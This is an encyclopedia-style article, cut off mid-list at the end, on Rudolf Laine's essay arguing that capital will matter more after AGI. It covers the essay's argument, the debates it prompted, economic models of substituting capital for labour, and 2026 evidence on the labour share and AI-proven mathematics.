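# "By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI": Rudolf Laine's thesis

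## What the essay claims and how readers took it

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is an essay by Rudolf Laine about what happens to ordinary people's power once machines can do their work. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Laine, who blogs about AI and society as L Rudolf L, published the essay in December 2024. On Substack he called it "Capital, AGI, and human ambition". The title used here, which is the title that remained in use, appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two forums where people discuss the long-run effects of AI.

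Laine thinks that money and machines will matter much more after AGI than they do now, and that people who have neither will matter less. He was arguing against the common belief that money will stop mattering because machines will make everything so cheap. Elon Musk has since stated that belief bluntly. Gizmodo's *World’s Richest Man Says Don’t Bother Saving for Retirement* quotes him telling podcast listeners not to worry about saving for a retirement ten or twenty years away, because "It won't matter."

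### The argument

Laine uses "capital" to mean both the things people build to produce other things, such as factories, data centres and software, and the money that can pay for them. Labour is human effort, mental or physical, that produces something of value. Laine then makes a very large assumption, that "labour-replacing AI" will do nearly all the tasks people now earn wages for better, faster or more cheaply, so that human work has almost no market value. Economists disagree about whether capital can replace labour so completely, but the rest of his argument depends on this assumption.

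Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. Labour-replacing AI arrives (the assumption).
2. Money can then buy results in the real world more easily than ever before.
3. Most people lose their leverage, meaning their ability to make powerful institutions respond because those institutions need something from them.
4. Outlier success ends: nobody can rise from little money or power to great influence through work or talent.
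5. No great levelling of wealth takes place, either within countries or between them (a separate premise, drawn from history).
6. So whoever holds a lot of capital when labour-replacing AI arrives keeps a permanent advantage, and the distribution of power can no longer change much. This is what people mean by "lock-in".

The claim about money may sound odd, since money already buys most things. Laine's point is that it is surprisingly bad at buying talent. A rich person who knows nothing about rockets can't easily tell a brilliant rocket engineer from a plausible one. Brilliant engineers are also rare, and the best of them often care more about a mission than a salary. Laine's examples are the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop and beat Samuel Langley's well-funded flying machine, and SpaceX, which overtook Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin. (A commenter objected that SpaceX never had less money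 than Blue Origin. If so, the second example fails, though the first still makes the point.)

AI would remove these obstacles, mostly because it can be copied. Today many rich companies compete for the same star researcher, but if that researcher were a program, every company that could afford the computing power could have a copy. Competition among copies would also lower the price, and the program would have no artistic vision or sense of calling that might conflict with what the buyer wants.

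People would also lose leverage through the same change. Most people have money because someone pays for their work, and they have some hold over governments because a strike in an important industry or a mutiny in the army can bring a state to a halt. Laine adds that for the past two centuries or so, states have had selfish reasons to want educated, prosperous citizens, who made them richer and stronger than their rivals. Those reasons weaken if AI runs the economy and the army. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a later series of essays, is built around this worry. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to everyone, would replace wages but not leverage, because people would then depend on the goodwill of whoever pays it.

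Laine supports the claim about outlier success by reviewing the routes by which people have risen from obscurity. Laine acknowledges that AI currently makes it easier to start a company, but an investment fund could later turn its money into hundreds of AI-run start-ups without needing founders. Laine expects human achievement in the hard sciences to end within a few years, since AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. Laine also argues that thinkers like Keynes or Hayek had influence partly because such minds were rare, and that AI would produce so many ideologies that human thinkers would struggle to be noticed. Laine thinks politics will stay more open to people than the other routes, because voters will probably want human politicians and because politicians write the rules. Laine is unsure whether AI makes military coups easier or harder, and doesn't consider a successful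 coup a good way to upset the existing order anyway.

Unlike the other premises, which follow from claims about AI, the premise about levelling comes from *The Great Leveler*, Walter Scheidel's history of inequality. Scheidel attributes the big reductions in inequality in the past to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and plague, and almost never to deliberate policy. Laine allows for an exception, such as a new political movement that grows quickly because people without jobs have time for politics. "By default" in the title means that Laine expects capital to matter more than ever unless people manage to do something historically unusual.

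### Three outcomes, none of them about poverty

Laine describes three worlds that could result. The best is like a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. The wealth reaches everyone and living standards are very high, but society is static. People's only real ambitions concern their own social circle, and anyone important owes their position to something they or a relative did before AGI. In the second, worse world, trillionaires hold almost unchecked power, and whoever had capital at the right moment forms a permanent aristocracy. In the worst, humanity dies out, perhaps slowly, as competition keeps rewarding those who spend on AI rather than on people.

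Laine says that, given strong enough AI, material comfort is not the main concern. He calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times and they gave 1% of it to people abroad, the gift could provide every person on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000.

The arithmetic holds up. Sixteen doublings multiply a fortune by 65,536, which Laine rounds to 70,000. For each person to end up with $500,000, the same 1% would have to give them about $7.63 today. That comes to roughly $62 billion for 8.1 billion people, so the billionaires would need to own about $6.2 trillion, which is close to what they owned in late 2024.

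The result depends much more on the assumption about growth. If wealth doubled every three months, 16 doublings would take four years. At 3% growth a year, they would take about 375 years. Laine has the fast case in mind and concedes that even basic comfort could be in doubt if growth is slower or if the transition strips much of the world of power. The calculation also assumes that the billionaires keep giving to strangers, a point one of Laine's readers later pressed.

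### Is it advice to save?

Many readers took the essay as a tip about personal finance. A blog post from six weeks later, *thoughts on the eve of agi* (2025), cites Laine's claim about capital alongside the conclusion that the best strategy seems to be accumulating as much capital as possible before AGI. It then gives the main counterargument, which it credits to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for detailed forecasts about AI.

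Kokotajlo had made that argument in the comments on LessWrong. When people like him say that money won't matter after AGI, he wrote, they mean that saving now to spend later is a bad plan, not that money will disappear. One reason is that the economy might end up under central command, with no use for money. Another is that savings might not survive the transition. Humans could lose control of the AIs, a war could destroy a great deal, or whoever controls the AIs could redistribute everything. If savings do survive, the world will be so rich that they add little to anyone's happiness. Someone who can buy a planet for the price of a house has little reason to mind getting only half a planet, but going without a decent home today in order to save is a real loss. People who want money to do good with face a similar problem, since they can probably do more by influencing AI now than by competing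 later with everyone else's savings.

Laine agreed with most of this. He thought a command economy was plausible but less likely than Kokotajlo did, and he accepted that for individuals the case for acting now rather than saving is very strong. If he had to advise a bystander, he would put building social connections ahead of money, because they help in more of the possible futures, including very political ones where money alone doesn't get you far. He also admitted that opening the essay with the line about money was "probably a confusing and misleading move on my part." Kokotajlo replied that they had been talking past each other. He was, if anything, more pessimistic than Laine about the essay's main question, since he worried more about coups and power grabs.

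Another commenter refined the point about happiness by separating two kinds of preference. Some are easy to satisfy, such as wanting a comfortable home, good health and time with friends, and in a very rich world a small amount of money covers them. Others are "scope-sensitive", meaning the person always wants more, such as more galaxies run according to their values. Money could matter a lot for these after AGI, to the extent that it buys power. But if the preference is altruistic, other people with resources may well share it, and then one person's savings again make little difference.

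Laine accepted this for individuals, but listed things people might want that abundance doesn't supply, even to someone who owns a planet. Some people want higher status than their neighbours, which not everyone can have at once. Some want positions in society to stay open, regardless of who holds them, or want future generations to have as much chance to shape the world as the present one.

Some commenters in the thread doubted that even selfish wants run out. One thought people would buy planets to turn them into computing power for their own minds, so the second half of the planet would be worth as much as the first. Another pointed out that people today can use intelligence to get money but can't use money to get intelligence, and that technology for altering oneself would reverse this. If they are right, one of Kokotajlo's arguments against saving fails. His others would be unaffected,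 because a war or a seizure of power would wipe out savings whatever their owner wanted them for.

Laine then added a note at the top of the essay stating its main point, that labour-replacing AI makes humans less important as an input to production, which gives society less incentive to care about them and makes existing powers stronger and harder to dislodge. The note also lists two misreadings. Some readers had taken "capital" to mean only money, and some had thought the worry was inequality between individuals rather than humanity's position as a whole. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the essay "great" in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025) but seems to have read it the second way, summing it up as a prediction of "eternal stagnant wealth inequality".

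### The "permanent underclass"

Meanwhile, a cruder version of the idea, the "permanent underclass", had become a joke among young people in the technology industry, and then a partly serious one. The phrase goes back to the 1960s, when Americans used it for factory workers left behind by automation, according to *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* ("A terrifying concept is going around Silicon Valley"), an article in the Chinese business press (格隆, 2026). Kyle Chayka wrote about its revival in the New Yorker in 2025, and the journalist Jasmine Sun wrote a long New York Times essay about it in April 2026.

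City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* quotes Sun's account of the belief that people have "a limited window of time to build wealth" before machines can fully replace them. After that, in this view, everyone stays in the class they are in, with the rich putting superintelligent machines to work and the rest living on welfare.

Sun doesn't hold this view herself. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* (2026), an interview with Rory Truex, she called the phrase a meme and a hyperbole, and doubted that most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe it. But she also reported that the great majority of the people she knows in AI expect it to increase inequality and reduce mobility, and that people in their twenties explain their choice of job by saying they have to escape the underclass. Sun interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy specialists for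 the essay, as she recounts in *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026), and most of them don't expect the extreme scenario. Her reporting is good evidence of a mood in one industry, but not that the mood is justified. Sun thinks that people who have only worked in software overestimate how easily other jobs will be automated.

Some replies missed Laine's version altogether. Anish Acharya, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the idea of an underclass as an absurd and gloomy fantasy, according to IT之家's *硅谷知名风投A16z合伙人：AI不会制造“永久底层阶级”，大家不必过度担忧* (2026). His evidence was that about 20 significant companies compete at each layer of the AI industry and that hospitals are still hiring radiologists. This is evidence against the claim that an underclass is forming now. But hiring in 2026 can't test Laine's claim, which is about a world where AI does the radiologist's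 job better and for less.

Alexander goes further in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (January 2026), which names Laine's essay as one of several that inspired the meme. He observes that the meme troubles well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they won't be oligarchs, and that poor people aren't the ones spreading it. He thinks the future most likely holds either annihilation or plenty for all, with only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" in between where a few people capture everything. Even then, he says, the reader will be fine, because Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. The worst case, he jokes, is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

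Alexander then draws the opposite conclusion from the meme. He argues that anyone who can change the world can find someone to pay them to do it, or not to do it. So if these are the last years in which a person can get rich, they are also the last in which a person can make a mark, and spending them on getting rich would be a waste. His model is St Veronica, whom Christians still remember after two thousand years for handing Jesus a cloth, while nobody can name the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year.

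This second half is very close to what Laine had already written. He ends the essay by urging readers to do something ambitious while the world is still open to change, and says he "will be sad" if anyone reads it and takes a job in quantitative finance. Reviewing the essay about a year after publishing it, Laine quoted Alexander's closing line against trying to escape the underclass and wished he had made the same point more strongly.

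Laine and Alexander disagree about the moon. Another LessWrong reviewer sided with Laine, arguing that Alexander relies too heavily on rich people staying generous towards distant strangers. The reviewer argued that such generosity depends on culture and may be an accident of the modern West rather than a reliable result of wealth, and that very powerful AI would change culture in ways nobody can predict. This seems right, and it also applies to Laine's own calculation about the 16 doublings, which works only if the billionaires keep giving. But Laine thinks people should secure that generosity while they still have leverage, whereas Alexander more or less counts on it. The reviewer's one complaint about Laine was that the essay somewhat overstates the end of social mobility, because people will go on winning and losing status, perhaps mostly through games.

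In the self-review, Laine says that the essay was about power, ambition and dynamism, that most of the discussion was about something else, and that the Substack title would have suited it better. Others can check his argument about power, which is that institutions that treat people well have thrived because doing so made them strong, and that AGI may end this. The part about dynamism is much less developed, though Laine offers one mechanism. The longer a social order lasts, the better people get at gaming its rules. In the past, a society that decayed far enough in this way collapsed, and its conquerors brought new rules. An economy run by AI might prop up a society that would otherwise have fallen, and let the decay continue. Laine admits that he has no general theory of why a fixed future seems so bad to him, and he leaves open how far modern institutions owe their decency to competition.

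## Whether capital can replace labour

Laine claims that money will buy results more easily than it does today, and that the owners of capital will receive nearly all income. Economists have argued more about the second claim. Either could be true without the other. For example, if AI becomes very capable and competition makes it very cheap, people with modest sums could buy a great deal, while the companies selling AI might earn little.

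### Money and talent

Laine argues that talent is hard to buy today because it is rare and hard to judge, and talented people are often unwilling to be bought. The start-up market is good evidence for this. Investors and large companies pay very high prices for a stake in the work of a few people, which would make little sense if they could get the same result by advertising jobs.

Talent is rare and hard to judge, and copying AI models helps with both problems. Laine doesn't expect the difficulty of judging to disappear, since AI systems are hard to test and may become harder. But once one buyer finds that a model is a brilliant researcher, every other buyer can use the same model, whereas a company that finds a brilliant person has found only one. A model will also do tedious work for anyone who pays, within the limits of its safety training. All this assumes that the best AI is for sale.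 If a developer kept its strongest model to itself, nobody else could buy the same talent.

A LessWrong commenter asked why AI would end the pattern of rich companies losing to upstarts. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had more money, data and chips than its rivals, yet in late 2024 the commenter judged it to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Laine answered that big companies hire and promote badly and communicate slowly, and that AI staff would fix much of this. If writing software cost almost nothing, Google could watch for any start-up that made money, copy its product and sell it to the customers Google already has. This answer works well for software but less well where the trouble is bad strategy at the top, which another commenter suspected in Google's case, because people would still decide what the AI staff worked on.

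Laine's main modern example, SpaceX, needs some correction. He called it "comparatively money-poor" beside Blue Origin, whose founder, Jeff Bezos, had $4.7 billion in 2000. A commenter disputed this, and thought that SpaceX's money perhaps came with more obligations because it was from investors and customers.

The figures mostly support the commenter. IndustryWeek's *Bezos, Musk Have Different Ideas About How to Pay for Space Race* (2017) reported that Bezos had sold $4 billion of Amazon shares in three years, mostly to fund Blue Origin. Forbes put his total spending on the company at $14 billion by January 2025, when it first reached orbit. But according to Osmonbekov's *Bezos' Blue Origin is raising outside capital for the first time* (2026), the US government alone has paid SpaceX about $15.7 billion since 2008, compared with $2.9 billion for Blue Origin. SpaceX has also raised money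 from private investors.

Still, the government was paying for rockets that worked. SpaceX reached orbit in 2008, before it received most of its government money, while Blue Origin, backed by one of the world's largest fortunes, took until 2025. The example shows that money can fail to buy a lead, though not that a poor company beat a rich one. It also shows that talent alone isn't enough, even now. Ars Technica's *Blue Origin may need external funding to hit ambitious launch targets* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive told staff its launch targets would take more money than "just one investor" could supply. By July, Blue Origin was trying to raise $10 billion, mostly from outsiders.

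### How income divides between capital and labour

The claim about income depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap capital for labour when prices change. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Economists often build it into a formula for output called the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

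Y = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight on capital, and r determines the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − r). If competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output, then:

capital income / labour income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^r

Accumulating capital increases its owners' share of income if r is positive and reduces that share if r is negative (an elasticity below 1).

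Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and K/L is 1, so a is 0.4 and the ratio of capital income to labour income is 2/3. If capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.067 at an elasticity of 0.5 (r = −1) and rises to 2.1 at an elasticity of 2 (r = 0.5). The table gives the resulting shares and two other results from the same formula.

| Elasticity | Capital's share of income | Wages, compared with the start | Output lost if everyone stopped work |
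|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 2.4 times | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times | 100% |
| 2 | 68% | 1.9 times | 54% |

Wages rise in every row, even where labour's share falls by almost half. If capital grows a thousandfold instead of tenfold at an elasticity of 2, capital's share reaches 95% and wages are 13 times their starting level. But a strike by every worker would then reduce output by only 9%, so people could be very well paid and still have almost no leverage. This is close to Laine's worry, and it doesn't require his full assumption that human work loses nearly all its market value.

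### Will the elasticity change?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, makes the best-known recent case that capital will replace labour. It begins with the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that the wealth of the rich tends to grow without limit relative to everyone else's. That growth can keep raising capital's share of income only if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour, is above 1. Trammell and Patel think it was below 1 in the past, so extra capital added little without more labour to use it, just as a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands.

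A good deal of evidence suggests that capital doesn't easily replace labour. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies reached that conclusion, at least for the United States. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have a smaller share of income going to capital. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. If machines could already replace workers, each new technology should have made growth permanently faster, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

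Trammell and Patel expect AI and robotics to end capital's dependence on labour, because the new machines could work without people. Robots that can do all the work would stay useful however many there were, so their owners' share of income would approach 100%. This prediction assumes full automation, and historical evidence can't support it because no past machine could do all the work. Trammell and Patel accept that if some important goods still need human labour, demand for that labour would soar and its share of income might rise.

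The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, perhaps to 70%, but disputes that it will reach 100%. Unless people and machines become perfectly interchangeable, a 100% share requires capital to keep accumulating forever. That happens only if the return on one more machine always exceeds what savers demand plus the value the machine loses each year. Returns could fall below that level if land or energy runs short, or if progress in chips quickly makes existing ones obsolete. Albrecht thinks cutting-edge AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year, so with 3% added for savers' impatience, the return would have to exceed 33%.

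In a worked example with an elasticity of substitution of 2 and a starting capital stock worth one year's output, the return on capital starts at 40% a year and falls towards 16% as capital accumulates, but never below it. If machines lose 5% of their value a year and savers want 3%, the required return is 8% and accumulation never stops. With Albrecht's required return of 33%, accumulation stops once capital has roughly doubled, and capital's share of income settles at about 48%.

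Albrecht is right that a high elasticity doesn't settle the matter. But hardware becomes obsolete quickly because newer hardware does more for the same money, and this improvement also raises returns. A robot factory that could build a copy of itself within a year would return about 100%, well above Albrecht's hurdle. A shortage of land would eventually stop the copying, though Trammell and Patel point out that natural resources now earn only about 5% of world income, and they think that share may stay low for a long time. The middle scenario, in which capital's share stops rising at about 70%, would be much better for ordinary people than Laine's because, as the table shows, such an economy would still lose more than half its output if they all stopped working.

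### Work that people want a person to do

Another objection is that customers will want some things because a human made or did them. The economist Alex Imas is associated with this argument, and Ben Thompson makes a version of it in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. Thompson points out that farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, while people moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined, such as podcasting. He expects a similar shift, with new jobs arising because people want human company, human imperfection and art by someone they know of.

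Trammell took the argument seriously enough to build a model of it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). A person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work the person enjoys. Machines can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one, so the formula is hardly biased towards human work. But machine-made goods become plentiful and human work doesn't. With L fixed at 1, human work gets 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. By then everyone has so many machine-made goods that more of them are worth almost nothing, and people spend their money on concerts.

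Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall in the long run. Many other things will also stay scarce, such as natural beaches, patented products and whatever helps one side win a contest. Time is scarce too, so someone with two hours to spare may choose dazzling machine-made entertainment over human-made entertainment, even if the latter is free. And clever machines will keep inventing things people want, so people won't run out of uses for capital in the way the formula assumes. He compares this to Coca-Cola, whose original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today. Americans hadn't tired of it, but other companies kept inventing alternatives.

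He also cites Hubmer (2023), who found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, which fits Thompson's argument. Yet labour's share of income fell as the country grew richer, because technology kept creating new uses for capital. This is decent evidence that a taste for human work isn't enough on its own to keep labour's share from falling, though it comes from a period when machines were far less capable. Trammell grants that people still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers.

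Even if Thompson is right, it's doubtful that this kind of work would give people much leverage. In Trammell's model, machines can build more machines without human help, so a strike by singers wouldn't stop a factory or an army. Trammell adds that most of the income might go to a few stars, which would keep labour's share up but do little for anyone else.

### Is "capital" too broad a word?

One LessWrong commenter agreed that AI would replace labour and that the future would be more unequal, but predicted that capital would become "a useless category". The commenter argued that once anyone can buy labour cheaply, value moves to whatever is still scarce, such as chip factories, electricity and rare earth minerals, and that this splits up the existing powers. Laine replied that chip factories and power stations are capital. The commenter answered that ice cream trucks are capital too, but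 owning one won't help much.

The commenter has a point about which owners win. AI could enrich a shareholder in a power station and ruin a shareholder in a recruitment agency, though both own capital today. But workers with no assets lose whichever owners win, so the objection weakens the idea of a fixed upper class more than the idea that labour loses its value.

### How far the assumption holds in late 2026

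Labour-replacing AI, in Laine's sense, hasn't arrived. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, as HRD America reported that December, although payrolls shrank slightly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour worked rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, far less than one would expect if machines were taking over most jobs.

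Labour's share of income looks more like Laine's prediction. In the second quarter of 2026, pay made up 52.8% of the value added by businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*; Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). Profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

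AI did not cause all of this. Crosby (2026) points out in *A new low for American workers* that the Bureau's measure stood at 63.9% in early 2000. It had fallen a long way before AI could do much office work. The drop from 53.7% to 52.8% between the first and second quarters of 2026 is quick, but corporate profits jumped 9% in the same quarter, and profits can jump for many reasons.

AI's results on direct tests of paid work have improved much faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Laine's assumption that capital can replace labour has therefore come much closer to true in 13 months for freelance work done on a computer, though the best agent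 still fails on most of the projects. The index doesn't cover physical work.

An economist in the LessWrong thread pointed out that jobs are bundles of tasks, and that a machine that takes over some of them has usually made the worker who does the rest more productive. This may be one reason employment has barely moved. The effect protects workers as long as some tasks remain that only they can do.

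AI is becoming cheap, as Laine expected. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated in December that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best one on sale. Both trends make it harder for a few AI companies to keep the gains as profit. They also help people with little money. The commenter who called capital a useless category pointed to lawsuits, which rich parties often win by overwhelming the other side with paperwork. He or she argued that one person with a good AI model can now match a legal team, and Laine agreed that this was a big benefit.

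How long this equalising effect lasts probably depends on the kind of contest. Trammell suggests that in a lawsuit, extra spending may stop helping once both sides have made their case as well as anyone could. If so, cheap AI lets a tenant compete equally with a rich landlord. In a war, the side that spends more may keep winning however cheap each unit of AI becomes. Free models don't change that, because running a million copies of one still takes a lot of chips and electricity.

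## Whether today's wealth would stay on top

Even if nearly all income goes to owners of capital, today's owners might not keep their wealth. Newcomers have often become richer than established families, and heirs have often wasted their inheritances. Laine thinks this turnover would stop after AGI, because newcomers would lose their ways of getting rich and existing owners would have little trouble keeping what they have. Most objections apply to only one of these two claims.

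### The routes up

Laine accepts that founders could stay useful in a narrow set of futures where AI remains a tool and they supply the drive and direction. One LessWrong commenter was more hopeful about small firms, since customers might prefer to buy an app from a neighbour than the same app from an investment fund. That preference could keep many people in business, but a firm that succeeds by being local will rarely make its founder powerful.

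Laine is less sure how AI will do at developing worldviews than at science, because nobody can mark a worldview right or wrong as they can a proof. He notes that Hayek and Friedman had more influence than Paul Samuelson, who dominated mathematical economics, because they offered a worldview as well as technical results. He still expects AI to crowd out human thinkers. He thinks the founders of new religions would face the same problem, though rising within an existing church is more like politics.

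Few people have risen through war since Napoleon, because a modern army needs a huge industrial base. AI could make coups easier, since fewer people would have to go along with them, or harder, since software can enforce a chain of command more strictly than custom does. Laine also mentions a possible "Napoleon-of-the-drones" who beats established armies with cheap weapons and new tactics.

Politics is the route to success that narrows least, though Laine sees complications there too. Cheap AI would help newcomers by lowering the cost of a campaign, but if expensive AI is noticeably better, AI would help the rich instead. He suggests avoiding elections, where millions of gifted politicians compete, and using political skill inside an organisation where few people have it, citing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as an example. Once AI staff supply the expertise, whoever wins the internal power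 struggles controls the organisation.

This last point weakens Laine's conclusion more than he acknowledges, because someone who owns almost nothing could still end up running an institution that owns a great deal. Another commenter pointed out that he also left out celebrity in sport, entertainment and the arts. Very few people could take either route, but that has always been true of outlier success.

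### Mathematics as a test

Laine's most testable forecast, made in December 2024, is that human achievement in the hard sciences will "probably end within a few years". Mathematics should be the first field where this comes true, because a computer can check a proof.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later with several checkers. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

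The result was one of many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how, within a few months, AIs and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says OpenAI had given its model about 4,000. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements rather than looking for a single exception.

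Human achievement hasn't ended, though. Alpöge is a mathematician, and so is Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with him on a major result about fluid flow announced the same day. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and mathematicians are still working through it. AI systems also build on human ideas. Roman Sauer, a mathematician whose reaction appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a favourite technique of his, and two papers that relied on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems.

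People also have a great deal left to understand. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, recounts that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his proof and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who absorbed the ideas in OpenAI's papers could do many new things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, but adds that people could leave the understanding to AI too.

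Laine's forecast looks good after only two years for solving problems that someone has already posed. Whether it holds for choosing problems, or for sciences that depend on slow experiments, remains unclear. Williams raises the possibility that this problem-solving ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

For social mobility, the cost of proving the theorems matters as much as the theorems themselves. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each of OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000 on average. A poor student could raise that much, but so could everyone else, so solving a hard problem would no longer show that the student was exceptional. Access to the best model may matter more than money. Alpöge used unreleased versions of Claude, which he could get through his job but couldn't have bought.

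### Google and the upstarts

Laine says that upstarts will not defeat the holders of capital. One commenter offered Google as a counterexample, based on the situation in late 2024. A second commenter thought that OpenAI's lead over Google was tiny even then, and pointed out that OpenAI was itself wealthy, worth about $150 billion and backed by Microsoft.

Google's position has since gone up and down. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model forced OpenAI into a "code red" effort to keep up, and credits the comeback partly to a cash-rich parent company. By the summer of 2026 Google had fallen behind again. Demis Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, day to day, and other senior researchers had left. Stratechery's *Nvidia’s Risky Business* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which put Google's odds of regaining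 the frontier at zero and blamed a slow and timid bureaucracy.

SemiAnalysis conceded that new leaders could start afresh, but gave them almost no chance. That verdict was premature, because by December the strongest publicly available models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The commenter was therefore right about the present. Two young companies caught up with one of the richest firms in the world, and Romero describes Anthropic's stock market flotation as the biggest in history. But Laine's claim is about a world where AI does the work of the researchers who left Google. The case also shows how old wealth can profit from a newcomer's success, because Google's shareholders gain something whichever laboratory wins. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) lists Google and Amazon among Anthropic's large investors. Anthropic also rents Google's chips and is buying them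 for its own data centres, and SemiAnalysis expects it to take more than a fifth of Google's chip shipments through the end of 2027.

### How a distribution could freeze

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014) set out a simple model of lock-in in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, a decade before Laine's essay. In it, whoever controls resources today controls what those resources produce tomorrow. Owners keep their share of the world only if they reinvest everything, so wealth shifts to very patient owners until they hold nearly all of it and the distribution stops changing. Someone who received a windfall of 1% of the world's resources could then keep that share for a very long time.

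Christiano calls this model "empirically untenable" as a description of the world so far, mainly because the most important resource is people, and nobody can own the next generation. Someone with 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of world income, since most income goes to wages. Governments tax some of the owner's income. The owner eventually dies, and the heirs or managers who take over want somewhat different things.

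Machines could remove each of these obstacles. If they do all the work, someone who owns 1% of them also collects 1% of what used to be wages. An owner could build a machine manager that shares the owner's values exactly, and keep copies of it running indefinitely. Christiano suggests that even political redistribution might stop if machines gained the right to vote and 1% of them shared the owner's values.

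Only the change in wages follows directly from labour-replacing AI. The changes involving managers and voters also require that people can set an AI's goals and be sure those goals will last, which nobody can yet do reliably. Christiano thought the freeze plausible but "very far from certain".

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (January 2025), Alexander reconstructs Laine's argument by reasoning that everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and will earn the same return, so each person's share of wealth will stay fixed. Laine's text doesn't include this premise. His argument requires only that people without capital can't catch up with people who have it, which could be true even if returns differed a great deal.

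Alexander then gives several reasons to doubt the result, including that inheritance divides fortunes. If a rich person has four children and each of them has four, an equal split leaves each grandchild a sixteenth of the fortune. Artificial wombs and robot nannies might let a rich person have thousands of heirs. But Alexander doubts that division would matter much, since some of the rich would keep their fortunes whole.

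Space settlement could also change how wealth is distributed. There are about 3,000 billionaires, and the galaxy has about 400 billion stars, so the stars' owners would need settlers. They might have to compete for settlers by offering good conditions, or they might fill the planets with their own descendants, who would be roughly equal to one another and would soon outnumber everyone on Earth. In the second case, measured inequality would be low, but only because the poor had become a tiny minority, and they would have gained no influence.

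His third reason concerns a saved basic income. Suppose everyone receives $50,000 a year and invested money grows a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent everything has only the next $50,000. Inequality would therefore appear at every level of society, and early savers would be far richer than people born later. But the savers would not catch up with the rich. A billionaire who earns the same return has $1 trillion, which is still 40,000 times as much as the saver has.

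### When returns differ

Trammell and Patel state more exactly what a stable distribution would take. After full automation, inequality of income would settle at a high level if everyone

1. faced the same tax rate,
2. suffered no shocks to their wealth,
3. saved the same fraction of income, and
4. earned the same rate of return.

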